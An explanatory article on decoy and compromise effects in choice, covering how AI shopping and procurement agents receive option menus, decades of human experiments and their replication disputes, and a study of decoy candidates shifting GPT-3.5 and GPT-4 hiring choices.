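# Decoy offers and the framing of options presented to AI shopping and procurement agents

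## How an AI agent buys, and what a decoy is

A decoy is an offer that hardly anyone buys but that changes which of the other offers people buy. A seller who wants customers to choose the more expensive of two products can add a third that costs even more and does less than the one the seller wants to sell. Sometimes that product then sells better. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied this effect in human shoppers for decades. Whether it also occurs in AI systems is now a question because they compare offers for consumers and firms, and some of them place the order.

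Those systems run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. A shopping assistant recommends options and leaves the choice to the consumer, while a shopping agent selects the product and may also pay for it. A procurement agent compares or selects suppliers for an organisation. Each works from a menu, the set of options it has when it chooses, and sellers and platforms strongly influence what that menu contains.

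### What agents could buy in late 2026

A year earlier, many of these products could not complete a purchase. Soper and Day (2025), in *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas*, described chatbots that collected product listings and gave the user a link to the retailer's site. OpenAI had already introduced Instant Checkout, which let users buy inside ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that it was prone to errors, that its fee put merchants off, and that OpenAI retired it in March 2026.

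Three launches in the autumn of 2026 illustrate the current state of shopping with AI agents. On 15 October Google opened its Universal Cart to US users of Search and the Gemini app. *An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026) describes it as a way to organise items from several retailers and track price drops, so the shopper still does the buying. On 21 October Walmart announced Agent Profiles, which let customers authorise individual agents, and a gateway that connects outside assistants to its shop (*Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, 2026). On 13 November OpenAI launched a wallet from which agents can pay by card, at first only for US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

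It is hard to tell how much people use AI shopping agents. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, Meta's agent Muse has more than 10 million users, but DoorDash and Uber report relatively few orders from agents.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a workshop owner needs a replacement pump and tells an agent to find one for no more than $150, delivered within two weeks. The steps below are based on several companies' products, which differ in detail.

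The instruction is the only part of the agent's input that the owner fully controls. In Google's plan for agent payments, described in *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop*, the user names brands, products and a spending cap, and the agent buys only when an offer meets those criteria. These limits rule out some offers but don't rank the rest. If three pumps qualify, the agent has to guess how much more the owner would pay to get one sooner. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) treats this as a principal-agent problem, the economist's term for delegating a decision to someone who knows less than you do about what you want or has other aims. An LLM never observes the user's preferences directly, so it infers them from the prompt, the conversation so far, past behaviour and any demographic details it has.

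Sellers and platforms control the next step, retrieval. OpenAI advises sellers to upload product feeds with current prices and availability, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Google shows a "Buy" button in its own checkout only for listings in which the seller has set a particular product attribute. Sellers can also keep agents out, as Amazon has done by blocking Muse from its site. The platform decides which feeds and websites to search. The price may also depend on who is asking. Swant (2026) reported in *Big Tech’s AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for ‘Surveillance Pricing’ Laws* that Google's protocol for connecting agents to shops pulls live prices that reflect inventory, discounts and loyalty data, although Google forbids merchants to show higher prices on Google than on their own sites.

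The model's developer also has some influence at this stage. OpenAI says on its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* that ChatGPT selects products based partly on responses it generates before considering any new search results. A pump maker that appears often in the training text could therefore have an advantage before retrieval begins.

Retrieval is the natural stage at which to plant a decoy, since it takes only one extra listing. Retailers have thought about how to reach agents. Walmart (2025) wrote that it needed advertising strategies and search-engine optimisation tailored to them.

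An extra listing still has to make the shortlist, which the platform controls. Wizard, a shopping agent that launched in February 2026, presents five products at a time and picks them with a proprietary ranking, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026). ChatGPT's lists are about as short. Profound, a company that studies how products surface in AI answers, counted 812,190 product cards across 201,137 runs of shopping prompts in June 2026, or about four per run. That count covers only the cards shown to the user, and the model may have considered more products. With so few places, an added offer will often displace another, unlike in an experiment that simply adds a third option to two.

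OpenAI states that ChatGPT's product results are not ads. In an earlier version of its help page, it also ruled out any influence from its partnerships. The current version omits that assurance, but the omission does not show that the ranking changed.

When ChatGPT compares pumps, it may simplify each seller's title and description, summarise reviews from public websites, and add its own labels, such as "Budget-friendly" or "Most popular". OpenAI warns that it does not guarantee or verify these labels. The price in ChatGPT's first answer typically comes from the first merchant on its list, who may not be the cheapest. An agent that works through a web browser can instead see the seller's page as designed, including badges and countdowns. The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP* explains that Shopify now offers such agents structured data, so they need not rely on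 screenshots or scrape the page. Whether an agent uses the page or the structured data may determine whether it receives the seller's sales phrases at all.

With a shopping assistant, the consumer makes the choice, while with an agent, the developer's model chooses on the owner's instruction from options that others have supplied.

The user regains some control at payment, though late. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each ChatGPT Wallet purchase and approves it with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a token to replace the card number. The review leaves out the rejected offers, so an owner who sees one pump at $120 can catch a wrong model or an absurd total but will not learn from this screen that another supplier offered the pump for $100.

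This approval step may become less common. Walmart asks customers to approve every purchase by default, but they can let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, according to the Polish round-up *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely. Most people seem reluctant for now. In a survey by the identity-software company Okta, cited in the same round-up, 31% of respondents would let an agent complete a purchase unchecked.

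### Three suppliers and two rules

Suppose Supplier A on the owner's menu charges $100 and delivers in 10 days, while Supplier B charges $120 and delivers in 5 days. Neither offer is plainly better, and a sensible buyer could pick either depending on how urgently they need the pump.

Then supplier C offers a price of $130 and delivery in 6 days. B is cheaper and faster than C, while A is cheaper than C but slower. A buyer who cares only about price and speed has no reason to choose C while B is available. C is usually called the decoy, B the target it is meant to promote, and A the competitor. An attraction effect is a rise in B's share of choices when C is added to the options.

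Two rules from choice theory describe how adding an option should affect the shares. Under regularity, adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Under a stricter rule, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are offered. The table applies both rules to invented results from 100 choices.

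| Menu | A | B | C | Regularity | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 50 | 50 | – | – | – |
| C added, first case | 38 | 60 | 2 | broken | broken |
| C added, second case | 45 | 50 | 5 | holds | broken |
| C added, third case | 49 | 49 | 2 | holds | holds |

In the first case, B gains ten choices when an offer that almost nobody chooses is added, which breaks regularity. The ratio of B to A also rises from 1 to about 1.58, which breaks IIA. In the second case, B stays at 50 and all five of C's choices come from A. Regularity holds because neither A nor B gains share, but the ratio of B to A rises to 1.11, which still breaks IIA. In the third case, C's choices come equally from A and B, so the ratio stays at 1 and both conditions hold.

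Any violation of regularity also violates IIA. If adding C leaves the ratio of A's share to B's unchanged and C takes a share c, then A's and B's shares are both multiplied by 1 − c, so neither can grow. A violation of IIA does not always violate regularity, as the second case shows.

The two cases support different conclusions. If the 100 choices come from 100 buyers, each with a fixed ranking of the three offers, adding C can move buyers only to C, not from A to B. The rise in B's share in the first case therefore means that somebody's choice between A and B depended on C. The second case may have a more ordinary explanation, which is that five buyers ranked C first, A second and B last, perhaps because they distrust supplier B. Those buyers would care about something besides price and speed, but their preferences would still be consistent. If a study leaves out the people who chose C and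 reports B's share of the rest, B rises to 61% in the first case and 53% in the second, which makes the second look like a small attraction effect.

Economists often model choice shares with random utility, in which the value of an option has a systematic part V and an unpredictable part ε, so that U = V + ε. Reusens and colleagues name the multinomial logit as one of the standard models of this kind. In words, the probability of choosing an option is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores on the menu. For an option i on a menu M:

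P(i | M) = exp(V(i)) / Σ exp(V(j)), with the sum running over every option j in M.

Divide the formula for A by the formula for B and the sum cancels:

P(A | M) / P(B | M) = exp(V(A) − V(B)).

The ratio does not contain C. The logit model therefore satisfies IIA, and so regularity, for any score values, as long as each option's score depends only on its own attributes.

In the supplier example, if the score falls linearly with price and waiting time, an even split between A and B means that B's extra $20 exactly offsets its arriving five days sooner, so a day is worth $4. Counting the wait at that rate, A and B each cost $140 and C costs $154. A logit buyer price-sensitive enough to choose C only 2% of the time would split the other 98% evenly between A and B, which is the third case in the table. To produce the first case, adding C would have to raise B's score by about as much as a $2 price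 cut would.

An LLM won't necessarily give an option the same score when the other options change. It reads the whole menu before it answers, so the text about C can affect its evaluation of B. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

### Which offers appear, and how they appear

Adding C changes which offers are on the menu. A platform can also keep only A and B and change how it presents them, for example by listing B first instead of second, adding a "Best seller" badge beside B, or writing "arrives in just 5 days" instead of "5 days". Menu framing is the order, layout, labels and wording of a fixed set of options. Regularity and IIA do not apply to it because both rules compare menus with different options. To test for a framing effect, researchers keep the options the same, change one element of the presentation and check whether the shares change.

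In practice the two kinds of change easily get mixed up. Adding C to the end of a list that runs A, B moves the target, B, from last place to the middle. If B's share then rises, the cause could be the comparison with C or the new position. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary the order both in the menus with C and in those without it.

Framing effects are also not always errors. A cue, meaning a short element such as a badge, a scarcity notice or a popularity claim, may give the buyer information that price and delivery time do not. Suppose the agent initially estimates a 50% chance that B is reliable, and knows that the platform gives its badge to 80% of reliable suppliers and 40% of unreliable ones. Seeing the badge should raise that estimate to 67%, which justifies choosing B more often. If suppliers can award themselves the badge, and reliable and unreliable ones do so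 equally often, the estimate should stay at 50%.

This makes experiments harder to interpret. Badges that a researcher attaches at random carry no information, but the agent isn't told this and may be applying a rule that serves buyers well on real sites. Its response is more likely to be a mistake when the cue only repeats a fact already in the listing, when the user has asked the agent to ignore such claims, or when the agent pays more for the badge than any information it might plausibly convey could be worth.

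## The decoy effect in people: experiments and explanations

Psychologists first built decoys to test choice theory. By 1982, experiments had repeatedly violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the principle that the relative preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is offered. They had not violated regularity, the weaker principle that adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) tried to violate regularity by adding a third option that the target beats and the competitor does not.

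The researchers asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Every option had only two attributes. In the beer question, the target cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while the competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. They tried decoys in four positions. The gains in the table are averages over all six products.

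| Type of decoy | Price | Quality | What it changes | Target's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | $1.80 | 40 | Quality now spans 30 points instead of 20 | 13 points |
| Extreme range | $1.80 | 30 | Quality now spans 40 points | 13 points |
| Frequency | $2.20 | 50 | Adds a price between the other two | 4 points |
| Range and frequency | $2.20 | 40 | Does both | 8 points |

Supplier C in the pump example belongs in the last row because it costs more than B, whose weakness is price, and its delivery time falls between A's and B's.

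Overall the target gained about 9 points, and its share rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoy. The gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets, but each decoy figure came from fewer than 41 students, so the individual numbers are noisy. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share was 53%, compared with 56% with the decoys, a much smaller difference. Huber and colleagues thought that many students had repeated their earlier answers.

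Later researchers used the name "attraction effect" for two different results. Castillo distinguishes results that violate regularity from those that violate only a more demanding consistency rule. Some of the field studies below cannot test regularity because they count only the people who bought the target or the competitor.

### The middle option and the need to justify a choice

An option may also become more popular without being better than another on both price and speed. Suppose supplier D offers the pump for $140 with same-day delivery. B now falls between A, which is cheaper but slower, and D, which is faster but more expensive. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) predicted that options would gain from this middle position, which is called the compromise effect.

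He tested this on 372 marketing students with televisions, apartments, calculators, calculator batteries and mouthwash. On average, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle one, and the increase was statistically significant in nine of 11 cases. The share choosing a calculator with 16 functions, for instance, rose from 26% to 48%. All the calculator menus had three options, so this result does not test regularity. Other menus included an option that students could see but not choose. The share choosing a battery that lasted 12 hours still rose from 40% to 66% when one of these unavailable options made it the compromise.

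Simonson proposed that people who can't tell which option they prefer look for a reason to pick one. A dominated option supplies a reason that doesn't depend on taste, because B is cheaper and faster than C no matter who judges the purchase. If so, decoys should work better on people who have to defend their choices. To test this, he told some students that the class would evaluate their answers and might ask for a justification, and promised the others confidentiality.

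The attraction effect was stronger among students who expected to be judged. In that group, 87% chose a $2.80 beer when it dominated the decoy, and 53% chose it when the other beer dominated the decoy. Among the other students, the figures were 67% and 57%. Across the four beers and cars tested this way, the gap was about 17 points wider when students expected to be judged.

Simonson also fitted a logit model with an added term for whether an option dominated another. The term's coefficient was 1.17, meaning that dominating another option multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 3.2. For students who expected to justify their choices, the coefficient was 1.61, which multiplied the odds by about five.

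The compromise effect responded differently. Expecting to be judged strengthened it in a pilot study but added only 2.6 points in the main study. A second experiment suggests why. Students thought choosing the middle option was less likely to attract criticism, but they did not find it easier to justify, and some called people who often choose the middle "wishy washy". They thought choosing a dominating option was both easier to justify and less likely to attract criticism.

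In a third study, 21 students thought aloud while choosing. Some of those who picked the dominating option first said that one attribute mattered more, so the decoy may not have affected their choice. The others took longer and more often said the decision was hard. Students explained about 65% of these slower choices by citing dominance or the option's overall attractiveness, compared with 23% of the remaining choices. People's stated reasons may not be their actual ones, but the pattern fits the idea that a decoy breaks ties.

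### The dispute of 2014

By the 2010s the decoy effect was a standard topic in marketing courses and popular books. Critics had noticed early on that the evidence came from an artificial task. Ratneshwar, Shocker and Stewart (1987) found that the effect shrank when researchers explained what the attribute values meant. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 38 studies, reported in *The Limits of Attraction*, to test whether the effect still occurred when options were not presented as tables of numbers.

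In most cases (27), participants could see, taste or touch at least one attribute of the options. For example, they drank cherry and grape Kool-Aid, with diluted grape as the decoy, or chose between hotel rooms shown in photographs. The decoy did not produce a significant attraction effect in any of these cases. It did produce one in four of the five cases where all the attributes were given only as numbers, and in two of the five where a picture or a description accompanied the numbers.

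The most informative tests kept the options the same and changed only their format. In one, people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33. Adding a decoy, a 28% chance of $30, raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37% when the probabilities were given as numbers, but only from 34% to 35% when they were shown on a shaded wheel. A test with televisions gave a similar result. The decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when picture quality was given as a numerical rating, but the share fell from 53% to 35% when quality was shown with sample images. That fall was only marginally significant, and a repeat with about 4,000 people did not reproduce it.

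Frederick and colleagues also tried to repeat the best-known classroom example, in which a magazine offers a web subscription, a print subscription, and a bundle of both at the price of print alone. In the published version, with 59 MBA students, adding the print-only decoy raised the bundle's share from 43% to 72%. Among picnickers who answered the same question in exchange for an ice cream bar, the bundle's share was 26% without the decoy and 23% with it.

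*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) raised similar doubts in the same journal issue. Yang and Lynn made 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 product classes and got 11 reliable effects, fewer than expected given the statistical power of their studies. According to *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024), 24% of Yang and Lynn's purely numerical scenarios worked, compared with 4% of those with images or verbal descriptions.

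Huber, Payne and Puto replied in *Let's be honest about the attraction effect* that a decoy should not be expected to sway people who already know what they want. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote them as saying that clear preferences between target and competitor weaken the effect, and add that the literature had studied only people who were close to indifferent. The effect also requires the buyer to notice that one option is better than another. The 1982 paper had already suggested that combined range-and-frequency decoys might be weaker because their inferiority is harder to spot. *Testing the strength* (2014), an experiment with offers that were difficult to evaluate, treats recognising that two options are comparable as a precondition for the effect.

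The first of these conditions accounts for some of the failures, since most people know whether they like cherry or grape. A 50–50 split between two drinks can come from 100 people who don't care or from 50 firm supporters of each, and a decoy can have much effect only on the first group. Strong tastes can't explain why a decoy worked when a gamble was shown in numbers but not when the same gamble was shown on a wheel. Ease of noticing might, because two entries reading "28%" are obviously equal, while two shaded wheels have to be compared by eye. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) still described it as unclear why the effect arises only in some domains.

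If the defenders are right about these conditions, the effect is real but a seller cannot count on it. The critics' results are hard to reconcile with the older claim that the effect is a general feature of human choice. Under either position, decoys could still work in comparison tables, where prices, delivery times and ratings appear side by side as numbers. An AI agent that receives structured product data gets its options in much the same form.

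### Decoys in real purchases

Shops rarely offer a clean comparison between choosing from two products and choosing from three, so Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, used loyalty-card records of 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They treated all the wines that customers bought in the same store on the same day as the options available there that day. For 20 pairs of popular wines, in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings on the wine app Vivino, they checked how buyers divided between the two depending on what else was for sale.

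The cheaper wine's share of the pair rose by about two percentage points when it beat the average of the other wines on both price and rating, and the better-rated wine's share rose by about one point when it did the same. Devine and colleagues summarise the effect as a shift of roughly 1%. The effect was larger when the wine beat a higher proportion of the others, and it almost disappeared among customers who often bought wine. The researchers estimate that a shift of 1–2% towards the more expensive wines would have brought in about £19,000 over three months for the menus they analysed.

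The design has gaps. Nobody recorded what was on the shelves, so the menu omits any wine that no customer bought that day. It can therefore leave out good decoys, which hardly anyone buys. Stores also choose their stock, and a branch with many poor-value expensive wines may have customers who differ in ways that the statistical controls miss. The analysis covers only purchases of the two wines in each pair, so it tests IIA but not regularity.

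An experiment can deal with the problem of stock. Kato and colleagues worked with pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans pay creators a monthly subscription. If a creator offers a basic plan at 300 yen and a fuller one at 500, the decoy is a third plan at 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan. In late 2022, the researchers identified 8,578 creators who had two plans and no decoy, and emailed 7,584 of them, chosen at random, to suggest adding one.

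Only 4.4% of creators who received the email added a decoy, compared with 0.9% of those who did not receive it. The researchers therefore used the email as an instrument. They divided the difference in sales between the two groups by the difference in take-up, about 3.5 percentage points, to estimate the effect on creators who added a decoy because of the email. They found a clearly significant rise in sales only among creators in the middle half of the sales ranking.

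Kato and colleagues report that rise as 5.7%, but their estimate is a coefficient of 5.75 on the logarithm of sales, which taken literally would multiply sales by more than 300. If take-up in the middle half was close to the average, the coefficient implies that creators who received the email sold about 22% more than those who did not, although only about one in 29 of them added a decoy because of the email. Decoys can hardly explain such a large gap. It may be due to chance, or the email may have led creators to improve their pages in other ways.

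The gain is also odd for an attraction effect, which should raise the average payment by moving fans from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen plan. Instead, the number of supporters rose and the average payment did not. The decoy may not even be inferior in this market, because a fan who wants to support an artist might willingly pay 1,000 yen for a 500-yen reward.

The same paper's observational data look more like a decoy effect. Before creators added a decoy plan, their new subscribers were no more likely than other creators' new subscribers to choose the fuller plan. Afterwards, the least active users' odds of choosing it over the basic plan were 1.71 times as high, and the effect was weaker for people who bought from more creators. That matches the pattern among wine buyers. But these creators chose to add the decoy, and they may have changed other things at the same time.

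Rafai and colleagues (2022), cited by Devine and colleagues, ran a large field experiment on a flight comparison website and found no attraction effect among its recommended options. Of these settings, the flight website is the most similar to a short list produced by a shopping assistant. The best guess, then, is that decoys outside the laboratory shift people's choices by a point or two, and often not at all.

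### How a decoy could change a choice

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for the decoy effect, and more than one may operate at once. We can compare these mechanisms using the three suppliers: A ($100, 10 days), B ($120, 5 days) and C ($130, 6 days). Each day is again worth $4 to the workshop owner.

**Range.** People may judge the size of a difference relative to the range of values in front of them. With only A and B on offer, prices span $20, so A's price advantage covers the whole range. Adding C widens the range to $30, and the same $20 now covers two thirds of it. Delivery times still run from 5 to 10 days, so B's speed advantage still covers the whole range. If the owner weighs the two advantages by these proportions, they are equal without C, but adding C puts B ahead by 1 to 0.67.

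The decoy, C, may also affect the choice by adding comparisons between pairs of offers. A simple model is a tournament that counts how often each offer beats another on an attribute. With two offers, A wins on price and B wins on speed, so they tie. When C is added, A beats both other offers on price, for two wins. B beats both on speed and also beats C on price, for three wins.

Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-dependent preferences*, take the size of each win into account. An option's score has one part that depends on its own attributes and another that adds up how well it does against each rival. For options x and y, the relative advantage is

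R(x, y) = advantages of x over y / (advantages of x over y + disadvantages of x against y).

At $4 a day, A and B each have a $20 advantage over the other, so both score 0.5. B has no disadvantage against C and scores 1. A is $30 cheaper than C but four days slower, which is a $16 disadvantage, so it scores 30/46, or 0.65. B's total is 1.5 and A's is 1.15.

The model explains the compromise effect by making disadvantages count for more than equal advantages, and large disadvantages disproportionately more. Suppose the menu is A, B and the same-day supplier D at $140, all equally good at $4 a day, and that a $20 disadvantage counts as $40 and a $40 disadvantage as $120. B is never more than $20 behind a rival, so it scores 20/(20 + 40) against each, or 0.67 in total. A and D are each $40 behind the other on one attribute, and each totals 0.58.

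Buyers can also compare how much each offer charges for saving time. Going from A to B costs $4 for each day saved, while going from A to C costs $7.50, which makes B look like a bargain. *Context Effects without Context* (2005) describes this principle, trade-off contrast, as a preference that depends on the other trade-offs in the set. Frederick and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate such a rate from a photograph, which may be one reason their visual decoys failed.

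In Simonson's account, the owner can't decide, and the fact that B beats C gives them a reason to choose B without having to recalculate anything. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) generalises this to the view that people often seek and construct reasons for their choices.

In *Reason-Based Choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2009) model the idea as a bargain between two sides of the same person. One side of the owner ranks the offers by price (A, B, C) and the other by speed (B, C, A). Each names its first choice, and if they disagree, each also accepts its second. B is then the only offer both accept. With only A and B, they would accept both offers and remain tied. The procedure also produces the compromise effect. When the offers are A, B and D, each side ranks B second, so B is again the first offer they agree on.

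**Salience.** Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, assume that buyers give extra weight to whichever attribute of a product differs most from the menu average. Suppose the pump would be worth $200 to the owner today and loses $4 of value with each day of waiting. A is then worth $160 on arrival, B $180 and C $176. When the menu has only A and B, B's price is 9% above the average and its value 6% above, so its price stands out. Adding C raises the average price more than the average value. B's price is now 3% above the average and its value 5% above, so its faster delivery stands out instead. A's low price still stands out more than its slow delivery. If the salient attribute gets a weight of 1.11 and the other 0.89, adding C raises B's score (weighted value minus weighted price) from 27 to 93, while A's stays at 31.

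**Accumulating evidence.** Some psychologists model a decision as a process that unfolds over seconds. In decision field theory, which Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend applied to menus of several options in 2001, the decision maker's attention switches between attributes. At each moment, every option gains or loses according to how it compares with the others on the attribute being considered. When the owner thinks about price, A gains $25 because it is that much better than the average of its rivals, while B loses $5 and C loses $20. When the owner thinks about speed, A loses $18, B gains $12 and C gains $6. With equal attention to both attributes, A and B each gain $3.50 per step on average, and C loses $7.

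So far A and B are tied. But a fraction of each option's total is also subtracted from the others' totals, and the fraction is larger the more alike two options are. C's total is negative, so subtracting a fraction of it raises B's total. A is too different from C to benefit much, so B pulls ahead, and its lead grows for as long as the owner keeps thinking.

**Inference.** The owner may instead infer from the menu how much speed is worth. Suppose the owner thinks a day is equally likely to be worth $3 or $5 in this line of business. If offers such as C appear on 60% of menus in trades where a day is worth $5 and on 30% where it is worth $3, seeing C raises the probability of the higher figure to two thirds. That raises the expected value of a day from $4 to $4.33, which makes B the better buy. Huber and colleagues suggested a related explanation, that people assume every option on a list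 must be popular with somebody. Choosing B on these grounds is not a mistake unless C is there for some other reason, such as B's supplier having posted it.

### Telling the explanations apart

These accounts agree about C at $130 but differ once the decoy or the circumstances change, for example if C charges $160 for the same six-day delivery.

| Account | C charges $160 instead of $130 | The buyer knows that someone drew the menu at random |
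|---|---|---|
| Range | Stronger: A's price advantage shrinks to a third of the range | Effect remains |
| Pairs, by size of advantage | Weaker: A's score against C rises from 0.65 to 0.79 | Effect remains |
| Reasons | No change: B still beats C and A does not | Effect remains |
| Salience | Disappears: B's price is now so far below average that price stands out again | Effect remains |
| Accumulated evidence | Unclear: C does worse but is less similar to B | Effect remains |
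| Inference | Depends on what the buyer reads into the higher price | Effect disappears |

The 1982 experiment included a version of the first test, since its extreme decoys widened the range twice as far as the ordinary ones. The target gained no more from the extreme decoys than from the ordinary ones. This counts against a pure range account and fits an account in which it matters only that the target beats the decoy. However, the groups were so small that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

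The evidence on the second test is less direct. Simonson cites two studies in which participants chose between gambles and then played one of them for money. Participants saw the full odds and prizes, so they had little to infer about quality, but a dominated gamble still shifted their choices. Inference therefore can't fully explain the effect. It could contribute more in a shop, where quality is uncertain, which would help explain why the wine buyers and subscribers with the most experience responded least.

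Varying how long people have to think should also distinguish between the accounts. Accumulation models predict that the decoy effect grows with deliberation, and Simonson's slow, hesitant choosers seem to fit that prediction. But Kato and colleagues review studies in which people were more susceptible when they relied on intuition or had just completed a mentally tiring task. The experiments with tiring tasks belong to a line of research on willpower that has replicated poorly, so they are weak evidence. Both patterns may also hold, if a buyer needs a moment to notice that B beats C and longer to realise that this doesn't make B better than A.

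An explanation of the decoy effect need not explain why people favor a middle option. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, prove this for a rule that scores each option by its rank on every attribute, then averages the scores, weighting each attribute by the attention it gets. Adding C leaves B first on speed and second on price, while A drops to third on speed, so B can overtake A. But the rule can't make a middle option more popular than both extremes. On the menu of A, B and D, B comes second on both attributes, while A and D each come first on one and last on the other, so all three have the same average rank if both attributes get equal attention. A seller who finds that decoys fail on some group of buyers therefore can't conclude that a middle option will fail too.

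Decoys can also backfire. In the Kool-Aid test, adding the diluted grape drink cut the share of the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%, a result just short of conventional statistical significance. Frederick and colleagues call this a repulsion effect and suggest that a bad product makes similar products less appealing, much as a poor brand extension can damage the original brand. In other visual experiments, rearranging the options on the screen turned attraction into repulsion.

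The calculations above leave out such a taint because they treat the suppliers as separate firms whose offers differ only in price and speed. If B and C came from the same supplier, the owner might take C's poor value as a sign of how that firm treats its customers, and A would gain. The inference account can easily explain this, since it allows buyers to draw bad conclusions as well as good ones from the added offer. An added offer that is similar to B but not clearly worse, such as $119 with delivery in just over five days, would mostly take customers from B. This similarity effect works against the seller who placed the extra listing. A decoy has to be close enough to the target for the comparison to be obvious, and bad enough that almost nobody buys it.

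## Decoy candidates shown to AI recruiters

The most detailed decoy experiment on language models so far is about hiring, not shopping. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as an experienced and fair recruiter and pick one candidate for a job. Their design follows the 1982 study of business students. The models chose between two candidates in the control condition, and the treatment condition added a decoy.

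The candidates for a nursing job had this much experience:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The prompt described the two skills as equally important, and the target and the competitor each have nine years of experience in total, so neither is better qualified overall. The decoy has less experience than the target in both skills but more patient care experience than the competitor. In the supplier example, C is likewise the decoy, B the target and A the competitor.

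The candidates for welder, house cleaner and software developer had the same numbers with different skills. For mechanical engineers and social psychologists, one of the two qualifications was a degree. The target had a PhD and three years' experience, the competitor a bachelor's degree and six years, and the decoy a master's degree and two years. The prompt doesn't specify how many years of experience a PhD is worth, so calling the degree and the experience "equally important" doesn't make the target and competitor equal.

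### Measuring the choice

Language models often favour an option because of its position in a list or the letter labelling it, so Valkanova and Yordanov ran each choice in all six orders of target, competitor and decoy and averaged the results. A model that always picks the first candidate would choose the target half the time from a list of two and a third of the time from a list of three. Adding the decoy would then appear to lower the target's share by 17 percentage points, so a fixed habit like this can hide a decoy effect but can't create one.

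Both models had to answer with a single letter. A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers could read these probabilities for GPT-3.5, so they added up the variants of each letter, such as "A" with and without a space before it, and rescaled the totals to sum to one. OpenAI did not provide the probabilities for GPT-4, so the researchers collected 100 answers for each order, or 600 per condition, and counted them.

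The decoy raised the target's probability in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in every occupation except mechanical engineer with GPT-4. These gains violate regularity as well as IIA, because the researchers measured the target's share of all choices, including any that went to the decoy. The average gain was larger for GPT-4. Valkanova and Yordanov show the sizes only in charts, but their significance test implies a rough minimum for GPT-4. With 600 answers per condition and a starting share near 50%, a gain must be at least about seven percentage points to be significant at the 1% level they used.

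Those averages combine very different results for different candidate orders. For a given order, GPT-4 often chose the same candidate almost every time. When the nursing list put the competitor ahead of the target, GPT-4 almost never chose the target without the decoy, but almost always chose it when the decoy was added at the top. An agent that makes a purchase once sees the offers in only one order, so a decoy may have no effect on its choice or may determine it.

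The 600 answers also come from only six orderings of one prompt for each job, so they show that these prompts produce a difference, but not that other wordings would. However, Valkanova and Yordanov tried four descriptions of the recruiter's role, from a five-word sentence to a long paragraph about fairness and precision, and found no significant difference between them.

### Which third candidates work as decoys

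The researchers then gave the third candidate every allowed combination of experience, from one to eight years, and education, from a vocational certificate to postdoctoral work. If only the target or only the competitor beat the third candidate, adding it generally raised the chances of whichever one beat it, but adding a candidate worse than both made little difference. This pattern is better evidence than the original six comparisons because it rules out the possibility that a longer list by itself favours the target.

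GPT-4's exception for mechanical engineers depended on the decoy's degree. The target's share rose significantly when the decoy had a PhD, like the target, instead of a master's. In general, when one qualification was a degree, the effect was strongest if the decoy and the target had the same degree. This resembles the 1982 result, in which decoys that matched the target on one attribute worked better than those that were worse on both. But when both qualifications were years of experience, decoys that were worse on both worked best. One possible reason is that two and five are easy for a model to compare with three and six, whereas ranking a master's degree below a PhD takes an extra step.

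Only a fairly small set of decoys produced the effect with GPT-3.5, while a wider range of third candidates shifted GPT-4's choice, and the shifts were larger. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect, choosing the target more often when the third candidate had one year in the first skill and eight in the second, which put the target in the middle. The target lost support when the third candidate was the balanced one, but this can be consistent with rational choice, since a balanced candidate may simply be a good one.

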